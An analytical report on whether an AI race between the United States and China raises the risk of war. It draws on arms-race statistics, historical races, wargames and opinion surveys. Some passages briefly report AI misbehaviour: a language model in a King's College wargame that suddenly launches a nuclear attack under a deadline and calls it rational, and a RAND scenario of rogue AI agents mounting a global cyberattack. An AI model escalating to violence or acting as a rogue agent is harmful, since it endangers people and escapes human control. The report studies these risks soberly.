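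Arms races seem to be a warning sign of war and probably also contribute to it somewhat. The twofold to threefold difference is better treated as an upper limit on their average effect than as an estimate, since part of the difference must come from the hostility that makes countries race.

### Major powers after 1945

*The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) extended the research to minor states. Mutual buildups made war more likely in disputes between two major powers or two minor states, but not in disputes between a major power and a minor state. But after the Second World War, the link between buildups and war disappeared in disputes between major powers and changed substantially in the other disputes.

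One reason is that major powers have almost entirely avoided fighting each other directly since 1945, except in Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought each other. Researchers cannot use statistical tests to identify which disputes are likely to become wars if hardly any do.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation for this peace, though trade, alliances and the memory of two World Wars could have contributed. Sample doubts that any single theory can explain it and points to a mixture of real threats, psychology and changing ideas about war. The data can't separate these causes because they all date from about the same time.

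### Military spending since 1948

Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, asked more broadly whether a country that raises its military budget becomes more likely to fight anyone. Their data cover 161 countries over 75 years and include every conflict that involved a government and killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. They compared each country with itself in other years, controlling for worldwide trends and whether it was already fighting.

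A 12 percent increase in military spending, the average size of a yearly change, had no significant effect on the risk of conflict in the short run, but was associated with a risk about 2 percent lower ten years later. Countries were in conflict in 26 percent of the years in the data, so this means a fall to about 25.5 percent. Raising spending by 12 percent every year for ten years, which would roughly triple it, was associated with a fall of only 8.3 percent, to about 24 percent.

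In the wars that did happen, battle deaths were 1.8 percent higher, or about 22 more a year, when all the countries in a conflict together spent 12 percent more. A country that spent 12 percent more lost 3.4 percent fewer of its own people, but its chance of winning rose by only about half a percent.

Benmelech and Monteiro regard their estimates as upper limits on the danger of military spending, because governments often raise spending when they expect a war, which can make spending look more dangerous than it is. The estimates could also understate the danger, since richer countries can afford larger armies and might be more peaceful for other reasons, but adding national income to the calculation barely changed the results.

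This appears to conflict with Gibler and colleagues because the studies measure different things. An arms race needs two sides, but in the country data a government that buys helicopters to fight rebels counts the same as one racing a neighbor. About 24 percent of the yearly observations involve a civil conflict and only 3 percent a conflict between states. Benmelech and Monteiro found that the long-run fall came entirely from civil conflicts, with no discernible effect on conflicts between states.

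They also looked at pairs of countries, which is closer to the older research. An 11 percent increase in a pair's combined spending had no significant effect on direct fighting between the two. The increase was associated with a fall in conflict, of about 5 percent after ten years, only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies. They suggest this means spending may deter conflicts between states even better than civil ones, which seems too confident. The sample contains at most 61 conflicts and leaves out pairs that never fought, some of which may have stayed at peace because deterrence worked. When they included every pair, the effect was no longer significant. Combined spending can also rise when only one country arms, so it isn't a measure of arms racing either.

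The reassuring short-run result also depends on the period. In samples ending before 1997, Benmelech and Monteiro's estimate of the effect of military spending on conflict was positive, and they accept that spending may have made conflict more likely in those years. The estimate had been shrinking since the 1970s, while civil wars became more common than wars between states. The earlier decades are probably a better guide to rivalry between great powers.

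### Applying the record to AI

Nearly all of this research measures military budgets or numbers of troops, and neither is a good measure of AI. Private companies pay for most American AI development, and the same data center can serve office workers and the armed forces. An index like Wallace's would leave out almost all of that investment if it counted only defense budgets, but would overstate the arms race if it counted all AI spending. A country's military AI could also improve quickly on a flat budget, because better models often cost no more than the ones they replace. The measures other than spending that Crescenzi and Diehl called for are therefore even more important for AI than for tanks and ships.

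The relevant part of the historical record depends on how AI affects nuclear deterrence. If AI leaves both countries with a secure second strike, the right comparison is the period since 1945, which includes an enormous arms race between superpowers that never fought each other directly. If AI made a disarming strike possible, the period before 1945, when arms races and wars between major powers were correlated, would become more relevant. We cannot predict from the statistics which of these will happen.

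If a serious dispute between the United States and China had a 2 percent chance of becoming a war without an arms race, a twofold to threefold increase would raise that chance to 4 to 6 percent. The true increase is probably smaller, because this calculation treats the whole correlation as causal and uses a ratio based largely on data from before nuclear weapons existed. But even one extra percentage point would be serious, since the war could be nuclear.

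If racing itself makes war more likely, an agreement to limit military AI would reduce the danger. If racing is mostly a symptom of hostility, such an agreement would help less, and the two governments would gain more by settling the disputes behind that hostility. Sample found that territorial disputes are much more likely than other disputes to become wars under almost all conditions. On that evidence, Taiwan may be a greater danger than any competition over AI models, though an AI race could make a dispute over the island harder to contain.

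None of these datasets records what leaders thought they would lose by coming second. The spending figures look the same whether both governments expected to survive losing the race or expected to be ruined by it. The statistics are therefore mainly evidence about the effects of building up arms, and offer almost no evidence about how much more dangerous a race becomes when leaders believe its stakes are binary.

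## Historical cases of technological races

Leaders' memos, speeches and intelligence estimates are a better guide to what they feared than military budgets are. In 1909, 1942 and 1957, officials or their advisers believed that a rival was much further along than it was, and their countries built weapons faster as a result. American leaders also considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programs but attacked neither.

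### The dreadnought race

In 1905, Britain had more than twice as many battleships as Germany. Then it built HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in December 1906. The ship had ten heavy guns, while earlier battleships usually had four, and steam turbines made it the fastest battleship in the world. Navies soon judged each other mainly by how many dreadnoughts they had. Britain's older ships lost much of their value, and Germany could compete in building dreadnoughts from a nearly equal position.

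Critics accused Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed for *Dreadnought*, of throwing away Britain's lead. His defenders replied, with good reason, that the United States and Japan were already planning battleships with more heavy guns, so the old fleets would have lost their value anyway, and that going first gave Britain a head start. Germany's first comparable ship entered service almost three years after *Dreadnought*.

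In 1908, Germany raised its building rate to four large warships a year. The following March, the British government told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The government had some grounds for concern, since Germany had promised contracts for two ships early and could make guns and turrets faster than the British had thought. Ministers had been arguing over whether to order four ships or six, but they ordered eight after a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait". In the spring of 1912, Germany had nine dreadnoughts, about half the number the government had said was possible.

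Even 20,000-ton ships in open dockyards could be hard to count in advance. Observers could see the hulls, but the pace of building depended on guns and turrets, which workers made inside factories. Unreleased AI models are similarly hard to judge from outside.

Britain still won the naval race. When war began in 1914, it had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers and Germany had 17. Britain had more shipyards and a much smaller army to pay for, and by 1912 Germany had begun to put its own army first. The dreadnought reopened the competition, but Britain's existing advantages in money and industry decided it. The same could happen again if AI makes existing weapons obsolete. It is unclear whom that would favor, since the United States has far more computing power but China has far more factories.

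### The Manhattan Project

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) places the peak of this fear among American scientists in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who led the atomic laboratory in Chicago, warned that the Germans might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready.

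Compton had no access to intelligence about the German program. He assumed that German physicists knew what the Americans knew and might have started earlier. The assumption was reasonable, but it also suited him, because he wanted the government to speed up his own program.

At about the same time, Germany decided against a crash program to build an atomic bomb. In *Are you really in a race?*, the AI policy researcher Haydn Belfield (2022) gives three reasons. German officials and physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. They needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons. And Werner Heisenberg, the program's leading physicist, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The Germans continued modest reactor research, believing that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

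The Allies were slow to learn that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German program was making no real progress. The British had a spy at a German scientific publisher, could easily track Heisenberg's movements, and saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Wellerstein thinks Groves was not fully convinced until the spring of 1945,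 when the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos over the news. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. *Rotblat Account* lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and some feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. The security chief at Los Alamos made Rotblat promise not to discuss his reasons for leaving, so he could not try to persuade them. He had to say he was worried about his wife in Poland.

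Fear of a German bomb had helped start the Manhattan Project, but by 1944 the project no longer depended on that fear. Rotblat recalled with dismay that in March 1944 Groves told dinner guests the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. In 1945 the United States used the bomb against Japan, which had no serious bomb program.

Belfield suggests that the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade. At its peak it cost 0.4 percent of US economic output, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime, and Soviet spies then stole its secrets. A ten-year delay without the project is possible but speculative, because the Soviet Union and Britain had both begun atomic research during the war, and the Cold War would have given every great power a new reason to continue.

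### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and two months later it launched Sputnik. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many ICBMs the Soviets would deploy. The CIA's internal review, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), describes how those estimates went wrong.

| Source | Soviet ICBM force around mid-1961 |
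|---|---|
| Estimate of December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles |
| Estimate of February 1960 | 140–200 launchers |
| US Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 launchers |
| Estimate of September 1961 | 10–25 launchers, later lowered |
| Daniel Ellsberg's later account | 4 missiles |

Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, recalled that the Soviet Union had exactly four ICBMs, all at Plesetsk. The United States had about forty. The September estimate, *NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), was less exact, suggesting that Plesetsk might have as few as two launchers, though four or more was also possible.

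The analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests, which they could monitor, but almost none about production or deployment. They would have preferred not to estimate how many missiles there were, but military planners needed numbers. Since they could not search most of the Soviet Union, they decided that finding no missiles did not mean there were none. They then assumed that Soviet leaders would build as many as possible. But the first Soviet ICBM was so cumbersome that the leaders had apparently decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better one.

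The assumptions mattered as much as the missing data. British analysts, working from much the same evidence, made more accurate forecasts of the Soviet ICBM force, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles. Even in September 1961, the US Air Force cited aggressive Soviet foreign policy as a sign that the Soviet Union had many ICBMs. This reasoning was circular, because the aggression was partly a bluff. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

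Better intelligence ended the dispute. The CIA (1975) credited spies, intercepted communications and photographs with closing the information gap in late 1961. The United States nevertheless continued its buildup and deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, because by then the program had supporters in the Air Force, Congress and industry, and no president wanted to look weak.

Belfield argues that the false alarm brought ICBMs forward by about five years. That seems too strong, because President Eisenhower had given the American ICBM program top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. The alarm probably had more effect on how many missiles the United States built. The Soviet threat was also real. In the September 1961 estimate, analysts also counted 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe, and expected the ICBM force to grow once the new missile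 was ready. By mid-1964, according to a later estimate that the State Department has published, the Soviet Union had 205 to 235 ICBM launchers. American analysts had been right that the Soviet Union intended to build a large ICBM force, but they had expected it a few years too early, which mattered a great deal for decisions about how to respond in 1958.

Correcting the mistake was also risky. In October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, announced in a speech that the United States was well ahead. Belfield thinks this humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later. Belfield also says the Soviet Union tested the largest nuclear bomb ever built, nine days after the speech, in response to it, but Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke. The link to Cuba is more plausible, since putting missiles there was a quick way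 for the Soviet Union to make up for its shortage of ICBMs.

### American debates over preventive attack

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders knew the monopoly would not last. Some people wanted to use it while they could. The mathematician John von Neumann favored attacking the Soviet Union. The historian Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) shows that officials took such ideas more seriously than people had assumed, especially after the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949. A year later, the secretary of the navy publicly called for a war to compel peace. The Air Force suspended the head of its war college for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

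The most practical argument against a preventive American attack on the Soviet Union was that it would not work. A 1949 military study, the Harmon Report, examined a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people but would destroy only 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, and that the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe. NSC-68, the secret policy paper that guided the American buildup from 1950, made the same objection and added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. President Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

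In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a private memo whether a duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war with the Soviet Union at the best moment. But in 1954 he rejected a military study group's proposal to consider provoking one, and his government formally ruled out preventive war. He doubted victory would be worth having, because somebody would have to govern a ruined territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

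Both presidents kept competing with the Soviet Union. Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950, and US military spending more than tripled during the Korean War. They preferred an arms race to a preventive war, which complicates the view that racing is the most dangerous option available.

William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) uses declassified documents to describe how the United States considered stopping China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. President Kennedy regarded a nuclear-armed China as a grave danger. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow find out whether Khrushchev would help stop the program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied air strikes, sabotage, and raids by agents from Taiwan.

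A State Department study in 1964 argued that the danger of a Chinese bomb did not justify the risk of attacking China's nuclear facilities. China's arsenal would be small and vulnerable for years, the United States could deter its use, and bombing would only delay the program. That September, President Johnson's advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. The bomb China tested the following month used enriched uranium. American analysts had expected plutonium and thought the enrichment plant was not yet operating. An attack on the suspected plutonium reactor could therefore have left the enrichment plant intact, and an attack on data centers could easily fail in the same way.

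American leaders held back partly because they saw the stakes as a matter of degree. They expected the United States to survive and remain strong after its rival had the bomb. The two cases are therefore only weak evidence about what a government would do if it believed a rival's success meant permanent subjugation. Both cases also involve the same country, which was far stronger than either rival.

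### Copeland on declining powers

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the states most likely to start major wars are militarily strong ones that expect a deep and unavoidable decline. His central case is Germany in 1914. Germany had perhaps the best army in Europe, but Russia had more than twice its population and was enlarging its army and building railways toward the German border. In the spring of 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign minister that Germany should fight before Russia became too strong. Copeland concludes that German leaders used the crisis that July to bring about the war they wanted.

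In Copeland's theory, a declining state that faces several other great powers needs a large advantage before it will attack, because it may have to fight more than one of them or emerge too weak to face the others. If it has only one rival to beat, it may attack even when the two are evenly matched. If AI leaves the United States and China far ahead of everyone else, the theory implies that the side expecting to decline needs less of an advantage to consider war.

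Copeland similarly attributes the war of 1939 to German fear of Soviet growth. The History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* puts more weight on the arms race with Britain and France. Hitler had hoped to rearm while they did not, but they responded, and by 1939 he accepted that time was against him but attacked Poland anyway. This case counts against the view that winning an arms race guarantees peace. But Hitler had planned wars of expansion from the start, so fear of falling behind explains the timing of the war better than its cause.

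Historians also dispute Copeland's account of 1914. Many think German leaders gambled on a small war in the Balkans, or that several governments blundered into a large one together. Even if he is right, Germany attacked because it thought it could still win. The United States had a similar motive in 1950 but no plan likely to bring a tolerable result. An attack's chance of success may therefore matter as much as the fear behind it. Nuclear war with China or the United States looks even less attractive than Truman's options did, but quiet sabotage of an AI project might not.

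### Mistaken races and AI

Belfield draws three lessons from the Manhattan Project and the missile gap: to check that a race exists before joining it, to be suspicious of secrecy, and to remember that a crash program needs scientists' support, which they can refuse. He and Christian Ruhl made a similar case to policymakers in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They call these episodes "mistaken sprints".

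They do not claim that every sprint is a mistake. They think American scientists were right to push for the bomb in 1942, given how little the scientists knew. Belfield is more troubled that neither program stopped once people learned the truth. A reader of his essay added that people become reluctant to abandon a project after investing heavily in it.

Belfield accepts that he chose his cases as cautionary tales, not as a fair sample. He mentions others that fit, such as the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American estimates put the Soviet long-range bomber force in the hundreds, although the Soviet Union built only 93 of the feared M-4 bombers. The Soviet Union made a similar mistake in the 1970s, when it wrongly assumed that the United States was secretly keeping its biological weapons and built the largest such program in history. Governments also underestimate their rivals. American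 officials who trusted the treaty banning biological weapons missed the danger from the Soviet program, and officials in the 1940s had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came. Nobody has counted how often governments make each kind of mistake.

Sprinting can be justified even when a rival is probably not racing. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the rival is racing, and that letting it win would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm from holding back is then 20 units. If a sprint would certainly prevent the loss and would do 10 units of harm, sprinting is better, even though there is an 80 percent chance that it is unnecessary. If the sprint's expected harm is 30 units, because it might lead to a loss of control, holding back is better.

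Reliable intelligence would help in both cases, since the country could sprint only when its rival did. It would cut the average harm from 10 to 2 with the less harmful sprint and from 20 to 6 with the dangerous one. Checking first, as Belfield advises, helps most when sprinting and holding back do about the same harm on average. If the sprint's harm is 20, equal to the average harm of holding back, good intelligence prevents 16. If the sprint's harm is 90, it prevents only 2, because sprinting is then hardly better than losing.

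Checking a rival's progress may be harder for AI than it was for missiles. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can easily fake progress in AI and lead others to chase abilities that nobody has. But Chinese companies publish many of their best models, so American officials know far more about Chinese AI than they knew about Soviet missiles in 1957. Still, they cannot easily tell whether a government has started a secret project. Belfield suggests looking for indirect signs, such as top researchers who stop publishing or unexplained use of computing power.

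A bigger difference is that companies build most AI, and for civilian customers. In 2022, Belfield feared that concern about China would one day lead people to call for an AGI sprint costing 0.4 percent of US output, or about $84 billion a year. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson assumes that four American companies will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. Even the lower figure averages $800 billion a year, nearly ten times the cost of Belfield's sprint, and it required no government order. Proof that China was not racing might have stopped a government program, but it would not stop these companies, because they are racing each other for customers.

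For the same reason, not all of this spending is part of an arms race. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defense analyst Paul Scharre calls the military side an "adoption competition" and notes that AI makes up only about 1 percent of the US defense budget. An official who treats every new data center as a weapon would repeat the error analysts made in 1957, when they forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have missiles because it was able to build them.

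### Ferguson on the atomic monopoly

Ferguson thinks the AI race could be more dangerous than the nuclear one. On a World Economic Forum podcast in February 2026, he said AI was probably the most important of the new technologies that make the current cold war "in some ways a more dangerous and unpredictable one" than the first. His June paper compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949. Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model able to find serious flaws in widely used software, and China had nothing like it. Ferguson thinks such models favor whoever strikes first, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to repair them all.

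Ferguson expects Chinese leaders to fear an American cyberattack and to consider acting first. Their most obvious target would be Taiwan, with its chip factories. They might not need to invade or blockade it. China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leave the United States to decide whether to fight over a customs dispute. Ferguson also thinks the war with Iran has used up American weapons that would help deter such a move, and that American leaders show less restraint than Truman did.

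The comparison supports only part of this. During the American atomic monopoly, the Soviet Union spied on the American program, built its own bomb, and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, but it did not attack first. The blockade put pressure on the United States without firing on its troops. The customs scheme looks much like that blockade, so the analogy makes a crisis over Taiwan more plausible than a surprise attack. China also has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked until 1949, so it has less reason to fear that a temporary American lead will be fatal.

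The monopoly has been much shorter too. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months. By December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had found that a Chinese model performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5. The shorter monopoly removes some of China's reason to act quickly, but it also lets more people misuse such models, another of Ferguson's fears. Truman's restraint is also less reassuring than Ferguson suggests, because his generals had told him that an atomic attack would not win the war.

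Ferguson also argues that people put nuclear fission to its worst use first. They built a bomb within about five years of explaining fission but did not open a nuclear power station until 1951, and today the world has about 12,300 warheads and 436 power reactors. AI has developed in the opposite order, with hundreds of millions of people using it before armies relied on it much. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's CISAC, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. To prevent that, Ferguson wants the United States and China to negotiate limits on AI and keep the most capable models from spreading. The Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up, but he thinks China should want them now, because it is behind.

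By September, the heads of the leading American AI companies were calling for slower development, and Ferguson had grown suspicious of how suddenly everyone agreed. But in *AIpocalypse Now* (2026) he still took the danger seriously, citing recent evidence of what AI models will do in pursuit of a goal. The atomic bomb could not pursue goals of its own, and this difference gives us a better reason than the comparison with the atomic monopoly does to think AI is more dangerous.

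## Wargames and surveys about an AI race

No leader has yet had to decide what to do about a rival on the verge of AGI, so researchers study that decision through wargames and surveys. In RAND's games, players who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive policies. American voters mostly want their country to stay ahead of China, but they also want strict safety rules, even if those rules shrink the lead.

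### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams act as the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. The teams choose research and policies and bargain with each other, and facilitators tell them what happens next. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

The teams often raced, which made the simulated world less stable. Sometimes the team in second place attacked the leader. Teams also made international agreements, though some later broke them. Even so, the games that ended well almost always involved coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

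The attacks by runners-up conflict with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that a country with AGI is more likely to attack than one trying to catch up. But players have less reason to hesitate than real leaders, because they know that powerful AI is part of the game and that nobody will die if they start a war. The games show how a runner-up's leaders might convince themselves to attack, but probably exaggerate how often real leaders would.

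Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied mostly on facilitators' recollections, so the frequencies they report are rough. People also remember a dramatic attack more easily than an uneventful round of research. The rules influence the lessons too, because coordination will tend to produce better endings in a game where careless AI development is dangerous. Many of the players had never used an AI system that could write a working program, let alone one that could help design its successor.

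### RAND's exercises

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play American officials advising the president during a crisis. According to Girven's account for RAND, the team had run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios. The players, who included policymakers, researchers and people from industry, spent more than 1,400 hours playing in total, which works out at about 13 players a session.

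*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company reports that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

The players disagreed about what to do, largely because they disagreed about AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Players' views on how large and lasting the advantage would be also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

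The players also disagreed about how to weigh the dangers of AI. Some worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity and recommended speeding up American progress or hindering China's. Others put more weight on safety and were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

The mathematical models predict this pattern, which is also some of the most direct evidence that belief in binary stakes makes people favor riskier policies. But the players held their beliefs before the game began. Someone who already distrusts China may be quicker both to believe in a decisive advantage and to recommend a tough response, in which case the distrust partly explains both.

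A randomized experiment could separate the two. *Algorithmic Stability*, a wargame study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, varied how much players knew about a rival's use of AI during a nuclear crisis. The players all had at least ten years of national security experience. In a similar experiment on AGI, researchers could tell half the groups that the loser of the race would keep most of what it valued, and the other half that it would lose everything.

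The size of the Chinese program in Two Moonshots already seems out of date. It was supposed to be alarmingly large, but $200 billion is only a quarter of the $800 billion a year that four American companies would spend under the lower of Ferguson's two figures. A government program with a deadline might still be alarming because it would show that Chinese leaders had decided to race.

In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its four runs found that the right response depended on who was to blame, and China was one of the suspects. A loss of control could therefore lead to a great power conflict if one government mistook an accident for an attack. This mistake would be easier to make during a race, because each government would already expect the other to attack.

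### The missing opponent

No participants play China in Two Moonshots. The Chinese program is scripted, so the exercise can show what Americans might recommend but not how Beijing would respond. For example, an American team that chooses sabotage doesn't face retaliation from an opposing team that has been debating its own survival.

A game with two national teams can reveal misunderstandings that neither side would notice alone. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation with an American and a Chinese team. The American team thought it was showing restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

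AI could produce similar misunderstandings. If an American laboratory delayed a powerful model for safety reasons, Chinese officials would see only the delay and might suspect that the US government was keeping the model for military use.

### What a game can show

An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, argues that wargames are valuable for learning how and why players make decisions, as well as what they decide. This makes the discussion after the game very important. A transcript may show that a team voted for a cyberattack, but only the players can explain that they expected the other side to strike within hours.

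Games are much worse for estimating the chance of a real war. If a game is played six times and no team starts a war, the chance of war in the next game could still be as high as 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 43 peaceful games, it could still be about 7 percent. Even these limits apply only to similar players following the same rules, and designers deliberately choose crises that are hard to resolve.

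### Language models as players

Some researchers have language models play the leaders, which makes it easy to simulate the same crisis hundreds of times. The results depend heavily on the model and the setup.

| Source | Crisis | What the language models did |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Institute | China and the United States over Taiwan | Played defensively, while a human team raised the stakes |
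| *Human vs. Machine* | China and the United States over Taiwan | Broadly resembled human teams, but could be more aggressive |
| King's College London | Nuclear crisis | One was passive until it faced a deadline, then launched a nuclear attack |
| War on the Rocks | Border dispute between nuclear powers | Avoided war in the first two versions |

The first comparison comes from the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024). Its human team also shifted attention from immediate provocations to broader strategy as the game went on, while the AI team's priorities hardly changed. In the game described in War on the Rocks, the models found a way out of the confrontation even after the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

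The deadline result from King's College London's *Shall we play a game* is the most relevant to an AI race. OpenAI's GPT had been so passive that its opponents learned to escalate without expecting a response. Given a deadline, it escalated suddenly and justified the risk as "rational under existential stakes". This resembles the commitment problem.

Wargames played by language models are weak evidence about what people would do. A model has no country to lose, and it can imitate the extensive strategic theory in its training data. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compared models with 214 national security experts, also found that the models' choices did not change significantly even when the instructions described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. Real leaders' personalities, though, affect their decisions. Such simulations would be more useful for judging whether governments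 should take a model's advice in a crisis.

### Who the public thinks is ahead

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 percent of US adults consider American leadership in AI extremely or very important. More adults thought China was ahead in developing AI than thought the United States was, and a third were not sure.

In a global poll by the British research firm Public First, much of the world also saw China as the leading AI power (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*). But comparisons of released models show China behind. Respondents may be wrong, or they may be thinking of robots, factories and cheap products, where China's position is stronger.

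GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, based on a 2018 survey, suggested that news coverage of China catching up might have influenced Americans' view of the two countries' research. It cited an estimate that China's AI capability was then about half that of the United States, and warned that exaggerating China's capability could worsen tensions.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* seems to conflict with Pew's 43 percent, probably because the surveys used different wording. RAND asked people to rate the importance of American dominance from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning critical to the national interest, while Pew used verbal labels. Someone who chose 7 on RAND's scale might call leadership "somewhat important" in Pew's survey. Men and older people gave higher ratings in RAND's survey, and people with no education beyond high school gave lower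 ones.

### Speed or safety

Pollsters have often asked Americans whether beating China is worth weaker safety rules, and most say it isn't. In March 2025, Change Research surveyed 2,299 registered voters, and a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the rules made American companies less competitive. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a later poll with similar results. In that poll, more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned giving up the American advantage.

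In the 2025 survey, a majority also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow down Chinese AI. Two majorities in one survey must overlap, so at least some voters wanted both. They might think the country can accept rules because it is ahead, which is close to Amodei's position, or they might not have considered what they would give up if they had to choose.

Some of these polls word the options in a way that makes caution sound easy. TIME reported on a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over moving as fast as possible to be first. The question described the careful approach as one that would keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter who cared only about beating China could reasonably have chosen it.

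Sponsors can also influence which questions pollsters ask. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a March 2026 poll that found more support for AI safeguards and copyright protection than for the view that leading China in technology is important. The Human Artistry Campaign, which represents musicians, actors and writers who see AI as a threat to their work, commissioned the poll. The result agrees with the other polls, but people can easily support safeguards when the question doesn't mention any drawbacks.

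### Experiments on the race message

An ordinary poll cannot show whether talk of a race changes opinions, because people who already fear China may pay more attention to such talk. GovAI's 2018 survey of about 2,000 American adults included an experiment that avoids this problem. All participants read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some, chosen at random, then read one of three short articles:

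- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- An arms race could increase that risk, and AI should serve all of humanity.

Only the second article clearly changed opinions, reducing support for more investment in military AI by about a quarter. The call to stay ahead had little effect. On average, participants weakly supported both military investment and cooperation with China, and support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other. GovAI concluded that people who warn about an arms race need to explain the trade-off between military investment and cooperation.

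Even the people who read no article were told that a race was beginning, so the experiment tested arguments about a race rather than the idea of one. The experiment is also eight years old, and none of the articles claimed that the loser would lose everything. It is therefore weak evidence about how Americans would react today if a president told them that national survival depended on reaching superintelligence first.

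### Fear of AI and support for military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI that differed in how lethal they were and how much control humans kept. As the researchers expected, respondents who thought AI beneficial were much more supportive of these uses. Unexpectedly, those who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive.

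*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in seven countries who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it. In its main experiment, participants rated policies whose features varied at random, and even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

Fear of AI might therefore increase support for both regulation and military AI. One explanation is the security dilemma, in which a person who thinks a technology is dangerous may want rules for everyone but still want to have it if a rival does. These are only correlations, though, and people who follow AI news closely might simply have stronger views on all these questions.

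### The public and the people who decide

Surveys of the public don't measure the views of the few people who would decide whether to race or attack. Those people have secret intelligence and advisers, and in a crisis they may have no time to consult anyone else. Public opinion has more influence on slower decisions such as budgets, as it did in Britain during the dreadnought race.

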